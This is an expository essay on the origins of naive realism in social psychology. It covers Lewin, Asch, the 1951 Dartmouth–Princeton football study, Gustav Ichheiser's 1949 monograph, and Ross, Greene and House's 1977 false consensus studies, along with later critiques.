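# Origins of naive realism: Ross and Ward's 1996 account and its intellectual antecedents

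## Background: Lewin and Asch on how people interpret situations

In social psychology, naive realism is the conviction that one sees things as they are and that reasonable others will see them the same way. The Stanford psychologist Lee Ross and his co-author Andrew Ward gave the idea its standard form in a 1996 book chapter, *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*, which divided it into three tenets: I see the world objectively; other people will agree with me if they have the same information and think about it reasonably; and anyone who still disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased. Much of this was older than the chapter, since Ross and Ward worked in a tradition that goes back to Kurt Lewin and Solomon Asch, who held that people respond to a situation as they understand it, which may differ from how an outsider would describe it.

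Philosophers also use the term "naive realism" for a theory of perception. Fischer and colleagues (2025) note that philosophers usually take the naive, common-sense view of vision to be consistent with Direct Realism, on which physical objects are directly present to the perceiver, with no mental image in between. John Dewey argued over the term in a 1916 chapter called *Naive Realism vs Presentative Realism*. Idealists of the time cited the way railway tracks seem to meet in the distance as evidence that what a person sees is a mental "content". Dewey replied that light and lenses explain the convergence, and that it also appears in photographs.

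The psychological claim concerns what people believe about their own perception, so it does not depend on whether Direct Realism is true. A philosopher who rejects Direct Realism may still be sure, during a disagreement, that the other side cannot see what is in front of them. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) make a similar point about colour in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*. People who learn that the colours they see depend partly on human sense organs still treat colour as a simple property of things.

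A construal is a person's own interpretation of a situation, which is what that person then responds to. An attribution is an explanation that names the cause of someone's behaviour, for example that she left early because she was tired, or because she is unsociable. The two are connected because an observer who explains what someone did has to assume something about the situation that person was in.

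### Lewin's life space

Lewin, who left Germany for the United States in 1933, expressed his view as the formula B = f(P, E), meaning that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment. The formula sets out what an explanation of behaviour has to include, but it can't be used for calculation. By E, Lewin meant the environment as it exists for that person at that moment. He called the person and this environment together the life space, so the formula can also be written B = f(life space). Each term depends on the other. Hunger makes a person notice the restaurants on a street, and seeing restaurants can make a person hungry, so person and environment can't usefully be measured separately and added together.

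Lewin counted something as part of a person's life space if it had an effect there, even if the person was not thinking about it. A child playing in the garden behaves differently when its mother is at home than when she has gone out, even though the child is not thinking of her the whole time. But an unnoticed icy step does not affect a visitor's decision to walk down it, although the visitor may slip and break a leg.

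Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, are having dinner in a third friend's kitchen. At half past nine the host looks at the clock. Ana takes this as a hint to leave, so she thanks him and fetches her coat. Ben knows there is a cake in the oven, so he thinks nothing of it and holds out his glass for more wine. A full description of the room would be the same for both of them and would predict neither action. They act differently because Ana's life space contains a host who wants to go to bed, while Ben's contains a host who is checking the time for a cake.

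As Ben experienced the evening, nobody hinted at anything, so he may decide that Ana is stand-offish, while Ana may decide that Ben is thick-skinned. Both are mistaken because each treats the other's behaviour as a response to a situation the other did not experience.

Ross had an academic link to Lewin, mostly through Leon Festinger. Ross took his doctorate at Columbia University in 1969 under Stanley Schachter. Schachter had gone to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1946 to study with Lewin, but Lewin died in February 1947, and Schachter finished his degree under Festinger, who had been Lewin's student in Iowa. This link is weak evidence that Lewin influenced Ross's ideas. Ross wrote his dissertation on eating in obese and normal-weight people, which has little to do with how people interpret situations.

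Ross's publications are better evidence, and they record his debt to Lewin on construal in general. In 1987 he contributed a chapter on "the problem of construal" to a volume on Schachter's influence. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995), which Ross and Ward co-wrote, names Lewin and Asch as the two leaders of social psychology who kept insisting on the importance of the actor's own understanding of a situation. It also mentions Jean Piaget, Frederic Bartlett and George Kelly, so Lewin and Asch were not the idea's only sources. *History of Social Psychology* (Ross, Lepper and Ward, 2010) endorses an earlier historian's judgment that Lewin did more than anyone else to shape the modern experimental field.

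### Asch and the object of judgment

Asch came to the question through a dispute about persuasion. The British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance* traces his interest in conformity to research on hypnosis and suggestion. In a typical study, people gave an opinion and then learned that an authority or a group held the opposite one, and many moved towards it. Researchers usually concluded that opinions are easy to sway, whatever their merits.

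Asch thought that this conclusion assumed something that had to be checked first. To say that a person has changed their mind about something, we need to know that they are still thinking about the same thing. He used the term "object of judgment" for what a person takes a question or statement to be about. If that object changes, the person's answer can change even though their opinions have not.

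Asch's 1940 study shows how this might happen. He asked students to rank a list of professions that included politics, after telling some that other students had ranked politics very high and others that they had ranked it very low. The rankings shifted toward what each group had heard, as the suggestion researchers would have predicted. Asch then asked the students what kind of politician they had been thinking of. Those who had heard the high ranking tended to have thought of national statesmen, and those who had heard the low one of local machine politicians. A person can consistently admire statesmen and despise ward bosses, and Asch thought most of the students were doing just that. They had used their peers' rankings to infer which kind of politician the question was about.

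The students explained their rankings afterwards, so a student who had simply given way to the majority might well have looked for a meaning of "politics" that made the new ranking seem reasonable. The interviews show that the meaning and the ranking changed together, but not which changed first.

In 1948 Asch reexamined a well-known 1936 finding by Irving Lorge that people agreed more with a statement when it carried the name of an author they respected. One of the statements was Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion" now and then is a good thing, which some readers saw under Jefferson's name and others under Lenin's. Researchers explained the difference by prestige, arguing that respect for the author carried over to the statement. Asch asked readers what they thought the sentence meant. "Rebellion" suggested something like political agitation or peaceful reform under Jefferson's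 name and violent revolution under Lenin's.

If that is right, the two sets of readers rated two different statements that happened to share their wording, so the gap between the ratings does not measure the power of prestige. The readers were being reasonable, since anyone trying to work out what an ambiguous sentence means will take account of who wrote it. Asch still held this view in *Opinion and Social Pressure* (1955), where he doubted whether one can generally change a person's judgment of something without first changing what that person knows or assumes about it.

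This is the part of Asch's work that Ross's group demonstrably used. Robinson and colleagues cite the 1940 study when they write that people in a dispute may be responding to a "different object of judgment", and that each side, not realizing this, may come to see the other as stubborn or illogical. Asch's students were not in conflict with anybody, and the idea that shifting meanings could lead to mutual hostility came later.

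### Who first said "naive realism"

Asch used the term "naive realism" in his 1952 textbook *Social Psychology*, four decades before Ross and his colleagues, although reference works commonly state that they coined it as a psychological term in the 1990s. Asch was describing the ordinary attitude to perception, in which people find nothing puzzling about knowing their surroundings: "Things are what they appear to be". He did not claim the phrase as his own, writing that others had "aptly described" this attitude as naive realism. He went on to say that the attitude gives a false picture of how we come to know things.

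Asch's use of "naive realism" falls between Dewey's and Ross's. He uses the phrase psychologically, to describe an attitude that people have, without judging whether a philosophical theory is true. But the passage is about objects and the qualities they reveal to sight and touch, and it doesn't discuss what a naive realist makes of someone who disagrees. In their 1966 work on perception across cultures, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits called much the same attitude "phenomenal absolutism". Robinson and colleagues mention that older term but say that they prefer "naive realism", for which they cite a 1991 chapter by Dale Griffin and Ross and the then forthcoming chapter by Ross and Ward, but not Asch. Asch used the phrase before Ross, but their article gives no sign that Ross took it from him. In the 1990s, Ross's group began using the phrase to explain disagreement.

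Asch still thought that people perceive a common world. In the same textbook he argued that two people who look at an object together can each see that the other is looking at it too, and that this shared field makes conversation and joint action possible. His conformity experiments depend on such a shared field. A participant judged the length of lines after several others, secretly working with Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. In a 1956 monograph on these experiments, Asch treated the majority as plainly mistaken and its opposition as arbitrary, which makes sense only if everyone in the room can see the facts about the lines. The participants seem to have thought so too. In a passage of the textbook that the British Psychological Society reproduces, the puzzled participant looks for the explanation in the lines, fidgeting, moving his head to see them from different angles, and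 getting up to examine the card more closely.

### One football game

"They Saw a Game," published two years after Asch's textbook, is the study psychologists most often cite to show that people at the same event can see different things. It concerned a football game between Dartmouth and Princeton, played at Princeton on November 23, 1951. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left with a broken nose in the second quarter, and a Dartmouth player broke a leg in the third. The referees penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, and Princeton won. For weeks afterward, each college's student newspaper blamed the other team for the rough play.

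Albert Hastorf, who taught at Dartmouth, and Hadley Cantril, who taught at Princeton, studied the quarrel in *They Saw a Game* (1954). A week after the game, they gave a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton undergraduates in psychology courses. Later they showed the same film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who marked each infraction they saw and noted whether it was mild or flagrant.

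| | Dartmouth students | Princeton students |
|---|---|---|
| Called the game "rough and dirty" | 42% | 93% |
| Called it "clean and fair" | 13% | 0% |
| Thought Dartmouth started the rough play | 36% | 86% |
| Thought Princeton started it | 2% | 0% |
| Thought both teams started it | 53% | 11% |
| Infractions marked against Dartmouth (mean) | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Infractions marked against Princeton (mean) | 4.4 | 4.2 |

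The film results are the more telling half of the evidence, because memory and newspaper reports cannot fully explain a difference that appears while people are watching. Princeton students marked more than twice as many Dartmouth infractions as Dartmouth students did. They also judged the infractions more harshly, rating about two as flagrant for every mild one, while Dartmouth students rated about equal numbers as flagrant and mild. A Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest had heard about all these infractions but could not find them in his copy of the film, so he wired the college to ask for the missing part.

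Hastorf and Cantril concluded that there had been many games, each as real to the person who experienced it as the others were to other people, and no game "out there" for spectators merely to observe. On this view, people do not hold different attitudes to the same thing, because the thing is not the same for them. This is close to Asch's idea of the object of judgment, though Asch would hardly have given up the common object. Cantril may have allowed for a real game when lecturing, though he and Hastorf rejected the idea in their published paper. In the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Unforgettable Game and Lecture*, one former student recalls him opening a class two days after the match by announcing that there had been three games: the one Princeton fans saw, the one Dartmouth fans saw, and "the real game".

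The psychologist Lee Jussim thinks later readers have drawn the wrong lesson from the study. In *Social Reality is Not Always What it Appears To Be*, he accepts that the study is a good early demonstration of bias, but argues that the data show far more agreement than bias, even among students with every reason to be partisan. Much of the data supports him. The two groups marked almost the same number of infractions against Princeton. Hardly anyone at either college thought Princeton had started the trouble, and only about one in eight Dartmouth students called the game clean and fair. Even the Princeton viewers marked only about 14 infractions in all. The game would have had more than a hundred plays, so if the film covered most of it, both groups saw nothing wrong with the great majority of plays.

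Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks, because Hastorf and Cantril compared totals, not plays, and two groups can reach the same average while marking different incidents. They also had no neutral count to compare with the students' counts, so their figures show that the groups differed but not who was in error. The penalty yards offer some limited support for Princeton's version. Still, Jussim's objection weakens the claim that there was no common game. It does much less to weaken the modest claim that Ross and Ward needed, which is that construals sometimes differ on the very points people are quarrelling about. A gap of five or six infractions is small relative to a whole game, but it was enough to sustain a dispute in the student newspapers.

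But even the modest claim does not amount to naive realism, because people can interpret what they see and know that they are doing so. Ana might leave the dinner thinking that she had taken the host's look as a hint and could be mistaken, or thinking that he had asked them to go. She fetches her coat either way, but she is a naive realist only in the second case. Lewin's formula fits both cases. The infraction counts also fit both, since Hastorf and Cantril do not report asking the students how they thought the other college had seen the game, or why.

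The closest they come is a question about why anyone had accused Dartmouth of dirty play, to which 70 per cent of the Dartmouth students answered that Princeton's star had been hurt. A writer in the *Daily Princetonian* went further. "Looking at the situation rationally", the writer could see no reason for Dartmouth's roughness, and added that the Dartmouth psychology was not rational. This is an excellent example of the attitude, but it comes from a newspaper column rather than a research finding.

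Ross called the idea that people respond to a subjective reality "the oldest and most self-evident idea in social psychology", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*. Ross and colleagues write that for much of the field's history, the idea served mainly as a warning to researchers, who learned to ask their participants how they had understood an experiment. Robinson and colleagues describe a second, less familiar insight about subjectivity, which is that people do not make enough allowance for construal when they explain or predict what others do. They took this insight from a passage that Gustav Ichheiser published in 1949, rather than from Lewin or Asch.

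## Gustav Ichheiser on why people fault those who see things differently

Gustav Ichheiser (1897–1969) came from a Jewish family in Kraków, took his doctorate in Vienna under the psychologist Karl Bühler, and worked in the city's vocational guidance office. He fled after the Nazi takeover of Austria in 1938 and reached the United States in 1940, but he never found a permanent academic post there, as Crespo (2015) relates in *No hay nada malo en ser diferente*. His monograph *Misunderstandings in Human Relations* appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1949. Two years later he entered a state hospital in Peoria, Illinois, with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, which he rejected. During his eleven years there he published one article, on Freud. He died alone in late 1969, shortly before the publication of *Appearances and Realities* (1970), which collected many of his earlier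 papers.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had worked with Ichheiser in Vienna as a student, thought his colleagues there had ignored him because he was much more pessimistic about the twentieth century than they were, left data out of his publications when they were excited about data, and kept away from every circle and group. In a later memoir, reproduced in *Marie Jahoda über Gustav Ichheiser* (1996), she says that a Canadian psychologist and another at the London School of Economics discovered his early writings about fifteen years before she wrote. Floyd Rudmin and colleagues published an account of his life and work in 1987, using the University of Chicago's archives. By the time Joerchel and Benetka (2018) edited *Memories of Gustav Ichheiser*, he was known as a forerunner of attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour.

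### From perplexity to fault-finding

In everyday life, people rarely feel that they are interpreting anything. When they hear a remark, its meaning seems to come with it. Crespo explains that Ichheiser thought misunderstanding began here, because people assume they perceive others objectively, and they overlook nothing as persistently as what they take for granted. Ichheiser distinguished between "expression", what an action shows of a person as seen from the inside, and "impression", what the same action means to an observer. People assume that the two coincide, and they notice this assumption only when something goes wrong.

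Suppose a town plans to close a street to cars. Ruth, who lives there with two small children, looks at the drawing and sees a safe street. It doesn't occur to her that having children affects what she sees, because the safety seems to be in the drawing, like the trees. At a public meeting, her neighbour Carl shouts that the plan is cruel. Ruth is perplexed, because he is holding the same drawing. She could conclude that the street looks different from his house, but then she would have to ask how far her own view depends on living in hers. Instead she decides that Carl is too muddled to follow the plan and too selfish to care about anything except his car, which resolves her perplexity without changing her view of the plan.

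Ichheiser described this way out on page 39 of the monograph. When people are perplexed to find that others see the world differently, he wrote, they tend to declare that the others have "some basic intellectual and moral defect" which keeps them from seeing things as they are and reacting normally. This implies that things really are as we see them and that "our ways are the normal ways". Ruth says only that Carl is muddled and selfish. Because she doesn't have to state the assumption about her own view, she is unlikely to examine it.

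Ruth knows that she and Carl disagree, but she wrongly thinks she understands why. In Crespo's summary, Ichheiser considered it normal for people with different positions and interests to misunderstand each other, and thought the more serious problem was that they do not realize it. He also thought that people can interpret almost any later event as confirming what they already believe. If Carl writes to the local paper to explain himself, Ruth may take the letter as further proof that he is self-absorbed.

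### Personality and situation

Ruth has seen Carl shouting, but she doesn't know that his elderly mother lives with him and cannot walk as far as the next street. Ichheiser discussed this kind of ignorance on page 47 of the monograph, in a passage that Gilbert and Malone (1995) quote in *The Correspondence Bias*. He wrote that everyone tends to explain other people's behaviour by their personalities rather than by their social situations, and he called this a type of "social blindness". An observer can see the behaviour but usually not the opportunities, barriers and obligations that make it sensible, so a reasonable person may look aggressive or odd. Ichheiser even claimed that many things would not have happened between the two world wars if the privileged had understood people who were living "in an invisible jail". That is a large historical claim, and it would be hard to test.

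Later psychologists call Ruth's mistake a dispositional inference, which attributes behavior to a person's lasting traits rather than to the situation. Gilbert and Malone name the monograph as one of four landmarks in the study of this error, along with a 1931 essay by Lewin, a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, and Ross's 1977 chapter *The Intuitive Psychologist and His Shortcomings*. They write that "no one was listening" to Ichheiser at the time.

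Jones and Harris asked students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen his side, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. The second group should have learned nothing about the writer's opinion, but still tended to think he believed what he had written, though much less strongly than the first group did. Ross later called the general tendency the fundamental attribution error.

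The experiment supports Ichheiser's conclusion better than his explanation. Ruth misjudges Carl because she can't see his situation, but Jones and Harris told their readers about the coach, and the readers still made the error. Gilbert and Malone argue that several mechanisms produce this mistake. One, lack of awareness, is close to Ichheiser's social blindness, but a different one must explain the Castro result.

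Parales-Quenza (2010) reports in *El error fundamental en psicología* that Ichheiser thought his own acquaintances made this mistake about him, blaming his troubles on his character and overlooking what he had been through. Jahoda saw a paranoid streak in him, but in 1945 Ichheiser told the Chicago sociologist Louis Wirth that he was the victim of a kind of "political neurosis" caused by the ideological conflicts of the age. After his release, he wrote that his incurable schizophrenia had miraculously cleared up when he received his first month's pay. Jahoda may still have been right, since Ichheiser could have been both ill and badly treated.

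Ichheiser also thought that people favour personality so heavily because modern societies had lived by an "ideology of success" since at least the French and American revolutions. This is the belief that success comes to people who are able and deserving. Anyone who holds it will tend to blame an unemployed man for being out of work, even when a slump has put half his street out of work too. Ichheiser had been writing about success since his years in Vienna, where he worked in vocational guidance.

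Parales-Quenza concludes that Ichheiser saw the preference for explaining behavior by personality as a feature of American culture rather than an error in how people process information. He points to later findings that the tendency is weaker in Asian cultures, which fit a cultural explanation. But this contrast is too sharp, because Ichheiser subtitled his monograph *A Study in False Social Perception* and wrote on page 47 that "we all" have the tendency. According to Crespo, Ichheiser generally held that some processes of perception are universal and unavoidable, while the values people build on them can change. On that view, individualism could strengthen a tendency that people would have to some degree anyway.

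### An essay without experiments

In the monograph, Ichheiser analyzed his observations of everyday life and what he had seen in Europe. He reported no experiments, partly on principle. In a 1948 note in the *American Psychologist*, he wrote that the social sciences needed criticism of their own hidden assumptions more than further research about "facts". He thought that researchers who valued exact measurement above everything would study what they could count and overlook what was too obvious to mention.

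The sociologist Richard LaPiere, known for a 1934 study comparing what hotel keepers said about ethnic minorities with how they treated them, reviewed the monograph with contempt. According to Crespo, LaPiere called it metaphysics rather than science and said that social psychologists had been studying such misunderstandings for years, for example in their work on prejudice. He seems to have been most annoyed that Ichheiser cited almost nobody. Ichheiser replied that LaPiere had found his essay both obvious and false. He took this as a sign of great originality, because what other social psychologists said was always one or the other, never both.

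It was a good joke, but it didn't answer the fair complaint about references. The lack of data matters more for the argument. When Ichheiser says that people "tend" to find a defect in those who see things differently, he is claiming that they do it often. Anyone can think of a Ruth, but most people can also think of someone who shrugged and said that it must look different from over there. The monograph can't establish which response is more common, or whether people blame ignorance before they blame character.

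### How the passage reached Ross

Robinson, Ross and their colleagues open their 1995 article with the page 39 passage. They acknowledge that Ichheiser had expressed their point about construal before they did, but they do not say they got it from him.

Robinson and colleagues discuss two errors that seem to contradict each other. People in a dispute may overlook that the other side interprets things differently, or they may know this and exaggerate the difference. The article traces both errors to naive realism, the attitude that the passage describes. Ruth's reaction to Carl is closer to the second error, because she knows that he sees the plan differently and attributes this to his faults. Robinson and colleagues also looked beyond the 1949 monograph, citing the 1970 book alongside Asch when they discuss differing objects of judgment.

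Ross and Ward's chapter was then in press, so Ross was using Ichheiser's work at about the time he and Ward set out the three tenets. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross quoted the passage again in 2004, at the start of their section on naive realism, and credited Ichheiser with the point that when other people respond differently from us, we infer that something about them must be the cause.

It is harder to say when Ross first came across Ichheiser. Fritz Heider cited Ichheiser in his 1958 book, which became the founding text of attribution theory, so any researcher in the field could have found the name there. Rudmin's article appeared in 1987. Gilbert and Malone, whose paper came out two months before the one by Robinson and colleagues, thank Ross for comments on an earlier version. Ross may have learned of Ichheiser from them, but he could just as well have pointed them to him.

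Ross's 1977 chapter has much in common with page 47 of the monograph, but that alone does not show that Ross had read it by then. Crespo and Parales-Quenza both want to establish that Ichheiser came first, yet neither presents the chapter as borrowing from him. Crespo says that attribution researchers hardly ever referred to Ichheiser.

Ross also had a source for the idea on page 39 in his own field, attribution research. In 1972 Jones and Richard Nisbett wrote that a person who believes he is responding to the reality of a situation will attribute someone else's different behaviour to that person's "idiosyncratic interpretations of that reality". Pronin, Gilovich and Ross quote this sentence too, and describe their own article as continuing a story that Jones and Nisbett had barely begun. Nisbett later wrote two books with Ross. The third tenet could therefore have grown out of attribution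 research without Ichheiser, and Ross's group might have found that he had stated earlier and better something they already thought.

### Ichheiser and the third tenet

Ichheiser, as in the third tenet, describes people who infer a fault in the other person from a disagreement because they treat their own view as the standard. But the first fault on Ross and Ward's list is being uninformed, which has no counterpart in the page 39 passage. If Ruth thought Carl was merely uninformed, she could explain the plan and expect him to agree, but she would have much less reason to explain it if she thought he had a basic defect. Ross and Ward's account therefore leaves room for a period of patience that is missing from Ichheiser's.

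Ichheiser says much about society that the three tenets leave out. The tenets describe what any person believes about any opponent, so they apply equally to both sides of a dispute. Ichheiser thought the two sides were often in very different positions, because people who suffer from a social barrier can see it, while those who benefit from it may not. In the 1970 book he discusses President Truman, who had apparently ridiculed Black Americans' marches against discrimination as senseless. Ichheiser answered that the marches made sense because they revealed certain facts about race relations that had been invisible. On this account, Truman's mistake had much to do with his own social position.

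In his 1948 note, Ichheiser wrote that the main source of tension between groups is that they really are different, and that prejudice is secondary. He wanted people to accept their differences and make agreements on that basis, without expecting everyone to end up seeing things the same way. Robinson and colleagues found that partisans usually overestimate how far apart they are, and worried that this would make them miss their common ground. Both views could be right, since people can exaggerate a real difference, but they lead to different advice. Wirth pointed out a weakness in Ichheiser's emphasis on difference in a comment on another of his 1949 articles. People differ physically in many ways, but racism focuses on skin colour, so a difference alone cannot explain the hostility.

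Ichheiser's account also depends on the assumption that people expect others to see what they see. Ruth was perplexed by Carl only because she expected him to agree with her. Ichheiser did not measure how much agreement people expect, or how far their expectations depend on their own opinions.

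## The false consensus studies of 1977

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Lee Ross and his Stanford colleagues David Greene and Pamela House reported four studies measuring how much agreement people expect from others. Students made a choice, or described themselves, and estimated how many other students would do the same. Those who made a choice generally thought it more common than did those who made the opposite choice. This difference is the false consensus effect, which Ross and Ward later used to support their second tenet.

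*False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines the effect the way its name suggests, as overestimating how many others agree with you. The 1977 definition is narrower because it compares the estimates of two groups, those who make a choice and those who don't. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him. Ross claims only that this man finds the walk less odd than the rest of us do. Both groups may also be wrong in the same direction, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in all 11 countries it covered underestimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is partly human-caused, by 3 points in India and 29 in China. The figures are for each country as a whole, so they don't show whether believers and sceptics gave different estimates.

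Ross, Greene and House cited an earlier report of the pattern, a 1931 study by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport in which students who admitted to more cheating also thought that more of their fellow students had cheated. Ross and his colleagues wanted to show how general the pattern was and to find out how it affects people's judgments of each other.

### Four studies at Stanford

In Study 1, 320 undergraduates each read one of four short stories. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there. After you say yes, he reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so the film can appear in a television commercial. The other stories were about whether a class should write its term papers individually or in groups, whether to pay or contest a speeding fine, and how to vote on money for space exploration. The students estimated what percentage of their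 peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves.

| Choice | Students who made it | Their estimate of how common it was | Estimate by students who chose otherwise | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write papers individually | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Back a cut in space spending | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |

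In every story, students who chose an option thought it was more common than students who rejected it did, but they did not always overestimate its popularity. Students who preferred individual papers underestimated their own support by about 13 points. The few who wanted group papers thought that 54 per cent of their peers agreed with them, when only 20 per cent did. Students who refused to sign the release correctly estimated, on average, that they were in the minority.

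Study 2 extended the idea from choices to personal characteristics. Eighty students sorted themselves into one of two categories on 35 items and estimated how many college students belonged in each. One item, about the removal of President Nixon from office, became unusable during the study. Of the remaining 34, 32 showed a difference in the predicted direction, but only 11 were significant at the .01 level. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63 per cent of students shared that expectation, while those who did not expect it estimated 35 per cent. Questions about everyday activities, such as playing tennis or watching television, produced hardly any effect.

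Answering a questionnaire has no real consequences, so Ross and colleagues also wanted to study a real decision. In Study 3 they asked 104 students to imagine that an experimenter wanted them to walk around campus for half an hour, wearing a sandwich board and counting the people who spoke to them. In Study 4 an experimenter actually made this request to 80 students. They could refuse without losing their course credit, and they answered privately by ticking a box.

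Of those 80 students, 48 (60 per cent) agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62.2 per cent of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0 per cent. The false consensus effect is the 29-point gap between these estimates. The estimate from those who agreed was only about 2 points too high, while the estimate from those who refused was 27 points too low.

Some of this accuracy among the agreeing students comes from averaging, because an underestimate for one sign offset an overestimate for the other. Half of the 80 students were asked to wear a sign reading "Eat at Joe's" and half a sign reading "Repent". For the restaurant sign, 70 per cent agreed, and they guessed that 61 per cent would. For "Repent", 50 per cent agreed, and they guessed 64 per cent. The gap between the estimates of those who agreed and those who refused was about 18 points for the restaurant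 sign, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and 40 points for "Repent". The combined figure of 29 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in any particular case.

### Judging people who choose differently

The students in Studies 1, 3 and 4 also rated the personalities of people who would choose each option. The midpoint of each scale meant that the rater had no reason to think the person differed from the average. Ross and colleagues added up the distances of the ratings from the midpoint, in either direction. A high total means that the rater drew strong dispositional inferences, but these could be flattering, so the measure does not show whether people found fault with those who chose differently, which is what Ichheiser had described.

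In Study 4 the students rated two fictitious people whom they believed to be earlier participants, one who had agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger inferences about the person who agreed (139.7) than about the person who refused (106.8). Students who had agreed drew only slightly stronger inferences about the person who refused (125.3 against 120.1). The difference between the two groups was in the predicted direction, but it came mostly from the students who had refused. In Study 1 the same difference was clear for the supermarket and term paper stories, marginal for the speeding fine, and negligible for the space vote.

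Ross and colleagues thought that the expectation of agreement might explain these ratings. If I believe that almost anyone would do what I did, my behaviour seems to follow from the situation, and anyone who acts differently seems unusual. Suppose Ruth, who liked the plan to close her street, thinks that nine in ten of her neighbours like it too. Carl's anger then seems to her to reflect his personality. If she thought that half the street was angry, she would be more likely to re-examine the plan. Ross and colleagues suggested that this could account for at least some of the evidence behind Jones and Nisbett's 1972 thesis that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by personality.

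They checked this with an analysis of covariance, which tests whether students who chose differently would still differ in their personality ratings if their estimates of agreement had been the same. The effect of the student's own choice became considerably weaker in every case. It remained significant for the supermarket and term paper stories, but not for the other two stories or for either sandwich-board study.

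The personality ratings and the estimates were closely connected, but this does not show that the estimates came first. A student who imagines a jeering crowd may conclude at the same time that most people would refuse and that anyone who agrees must be peculiar.

### Why people expect agreement

Earlier writers had mostly explained such findings by motives. People like to feel that their behaviour is a sensible response to circumstances, and they find it comforting to think that most others would do the same. Ross and colleagues could not rule this out, but they could show that the effect also held for real choices. The gap was about as large when students faced the real request (29 points) as when they imagined it (31).

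They also proposed explanations that involve no such wish. People mostly know others who resemble them, so their friends are a biased sample of the population. People also find their own choice easier to remember and imagine than the alternative, and they tend to judge what comes easily to mind as more common. Ross and colleagues took this idea, called "availability", from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

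Their last explanation was that people have to fill in details that a description leaves out. A student reading the supermarket story had to imagine the interviewer. One who pictured a charming man would expect to sign the release and would expect others to sign, while one who pictured a pushy salesman would expect to refuse and would expect others to refuse. Even in Study 4, where everyone met the same experimenter, some students may have thought mainly about being laughed at, and others about letting him down.

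This is the same idea as construal. Ana, who took her host's glance at the clock as a hint, would probably say that most guests would have fetched their coats, while Ben would say that hardly any would. Each is predicting how people would respond to the situation as he or she understands it, and neither needs to assume that other people share their character or manners. Their mistake is overlooking that other guests might understand the situation differently.

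Thomas Gilovich, who later wrote with Pronin and Ross about naive realism, tested this explanation in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). He first found that the effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. Because such questions might also differ from others in many other ways, he then asked people either a general or a specific version of the same question. The general version produced the larger effect. In two further studies, people who made different choices had interpreted the options differently, and people he led to interpret the options the same way tended to make the same choice.

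The comparison of general and specific wording is the best evidence here, because Gilovich himself varied how much room people had for interpretation. It supports the view that construal is one of several causes of the false consensus effect. It also brings the effect closer to naive realism, since Gilovich argues that people treat their choice as a response to the options themselves and overlook their own interpretation of them.

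### Whether it is an error

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that two groups who give different estimates of the same percentage may both be reasoning well, even though at least one estimate must be wrong. A student who has just agreed or refused to wear a sandwich board knows one person's choice, their own. Students who agreed therefore have different evidence from students who refused, and ought to give different estimates.

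Dawes's argument can be put in terms of an urn. Suppose it holds a large number of blue and red chips, and every mixture of the two colours is equally likely. Before drawing, your best estimate is that half the chips are blue. You draw one, and it is blue. An urn with only red chips is now impossible, and an urn that is 80 per cent blue has become four times as likely as one that is 20 per cent blue. If *p* is the proportion of blue chips, each possible value of *p* now has a weight proportional to *p*, and the average is

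∫*p*² d*p* ÷ ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. More generally, after *k* blue chips in *n* draws, the best estimate for the next chip is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If students treat their own choice as the one chip drawn, those who agree should therefore estimate that two thirds of students would agree, and those who refuse should estimate one third. This gap of 33 points is slightly larger than the 29 that Ross and colleagues observed in Study 4, so by this standard the students hardly overestimated.

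The calculation assumes, however, that the students knew nothing else about their peers. The more people you have observed, the less one extra case should change your estimate. If two students have seen the same *n* other people decide, and then make opposite choices themselves, their estimates should differ by 1/(*n* + 3). If they have seen ten people decide, the difference is about 8 percentage points. The average gap of 17 points in Study 1 is about what the formula gives for students who had observed three people.

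In Study 2, men's and women's estimates of the percentage of male students at Stanford differed by less than 2 points because both could see who was on campus. But probably none of the students in Study 4 had ever seen anyone decide whether to wear a sandwich board. They must have known something relevant about how students behave, but Ross and colleagues did not measure how much. We therefore cannot tell from their data to what extent the gap was an error.

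Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, looked for the part of the effect that reasonable inference could not explain. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later how many adults would agree. The true percentages came from national figures. Someone who gave their own answers the right weight would still make mistakes, but would not systematically overestimate agreement with the statements they had endorsed. The students did, although the average correlation was small (.16). The bias persisted when the researchers explained it beforehand, or when they showed the students the true percentage after each estimate.

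The same experiment supports Dawes in one respect. The students' estimates were slightly related to the true percentages, but not after Krueger and Clement statistically controlled for the students' own answers. Those answers were useful evidence, but the students relied on them too much.

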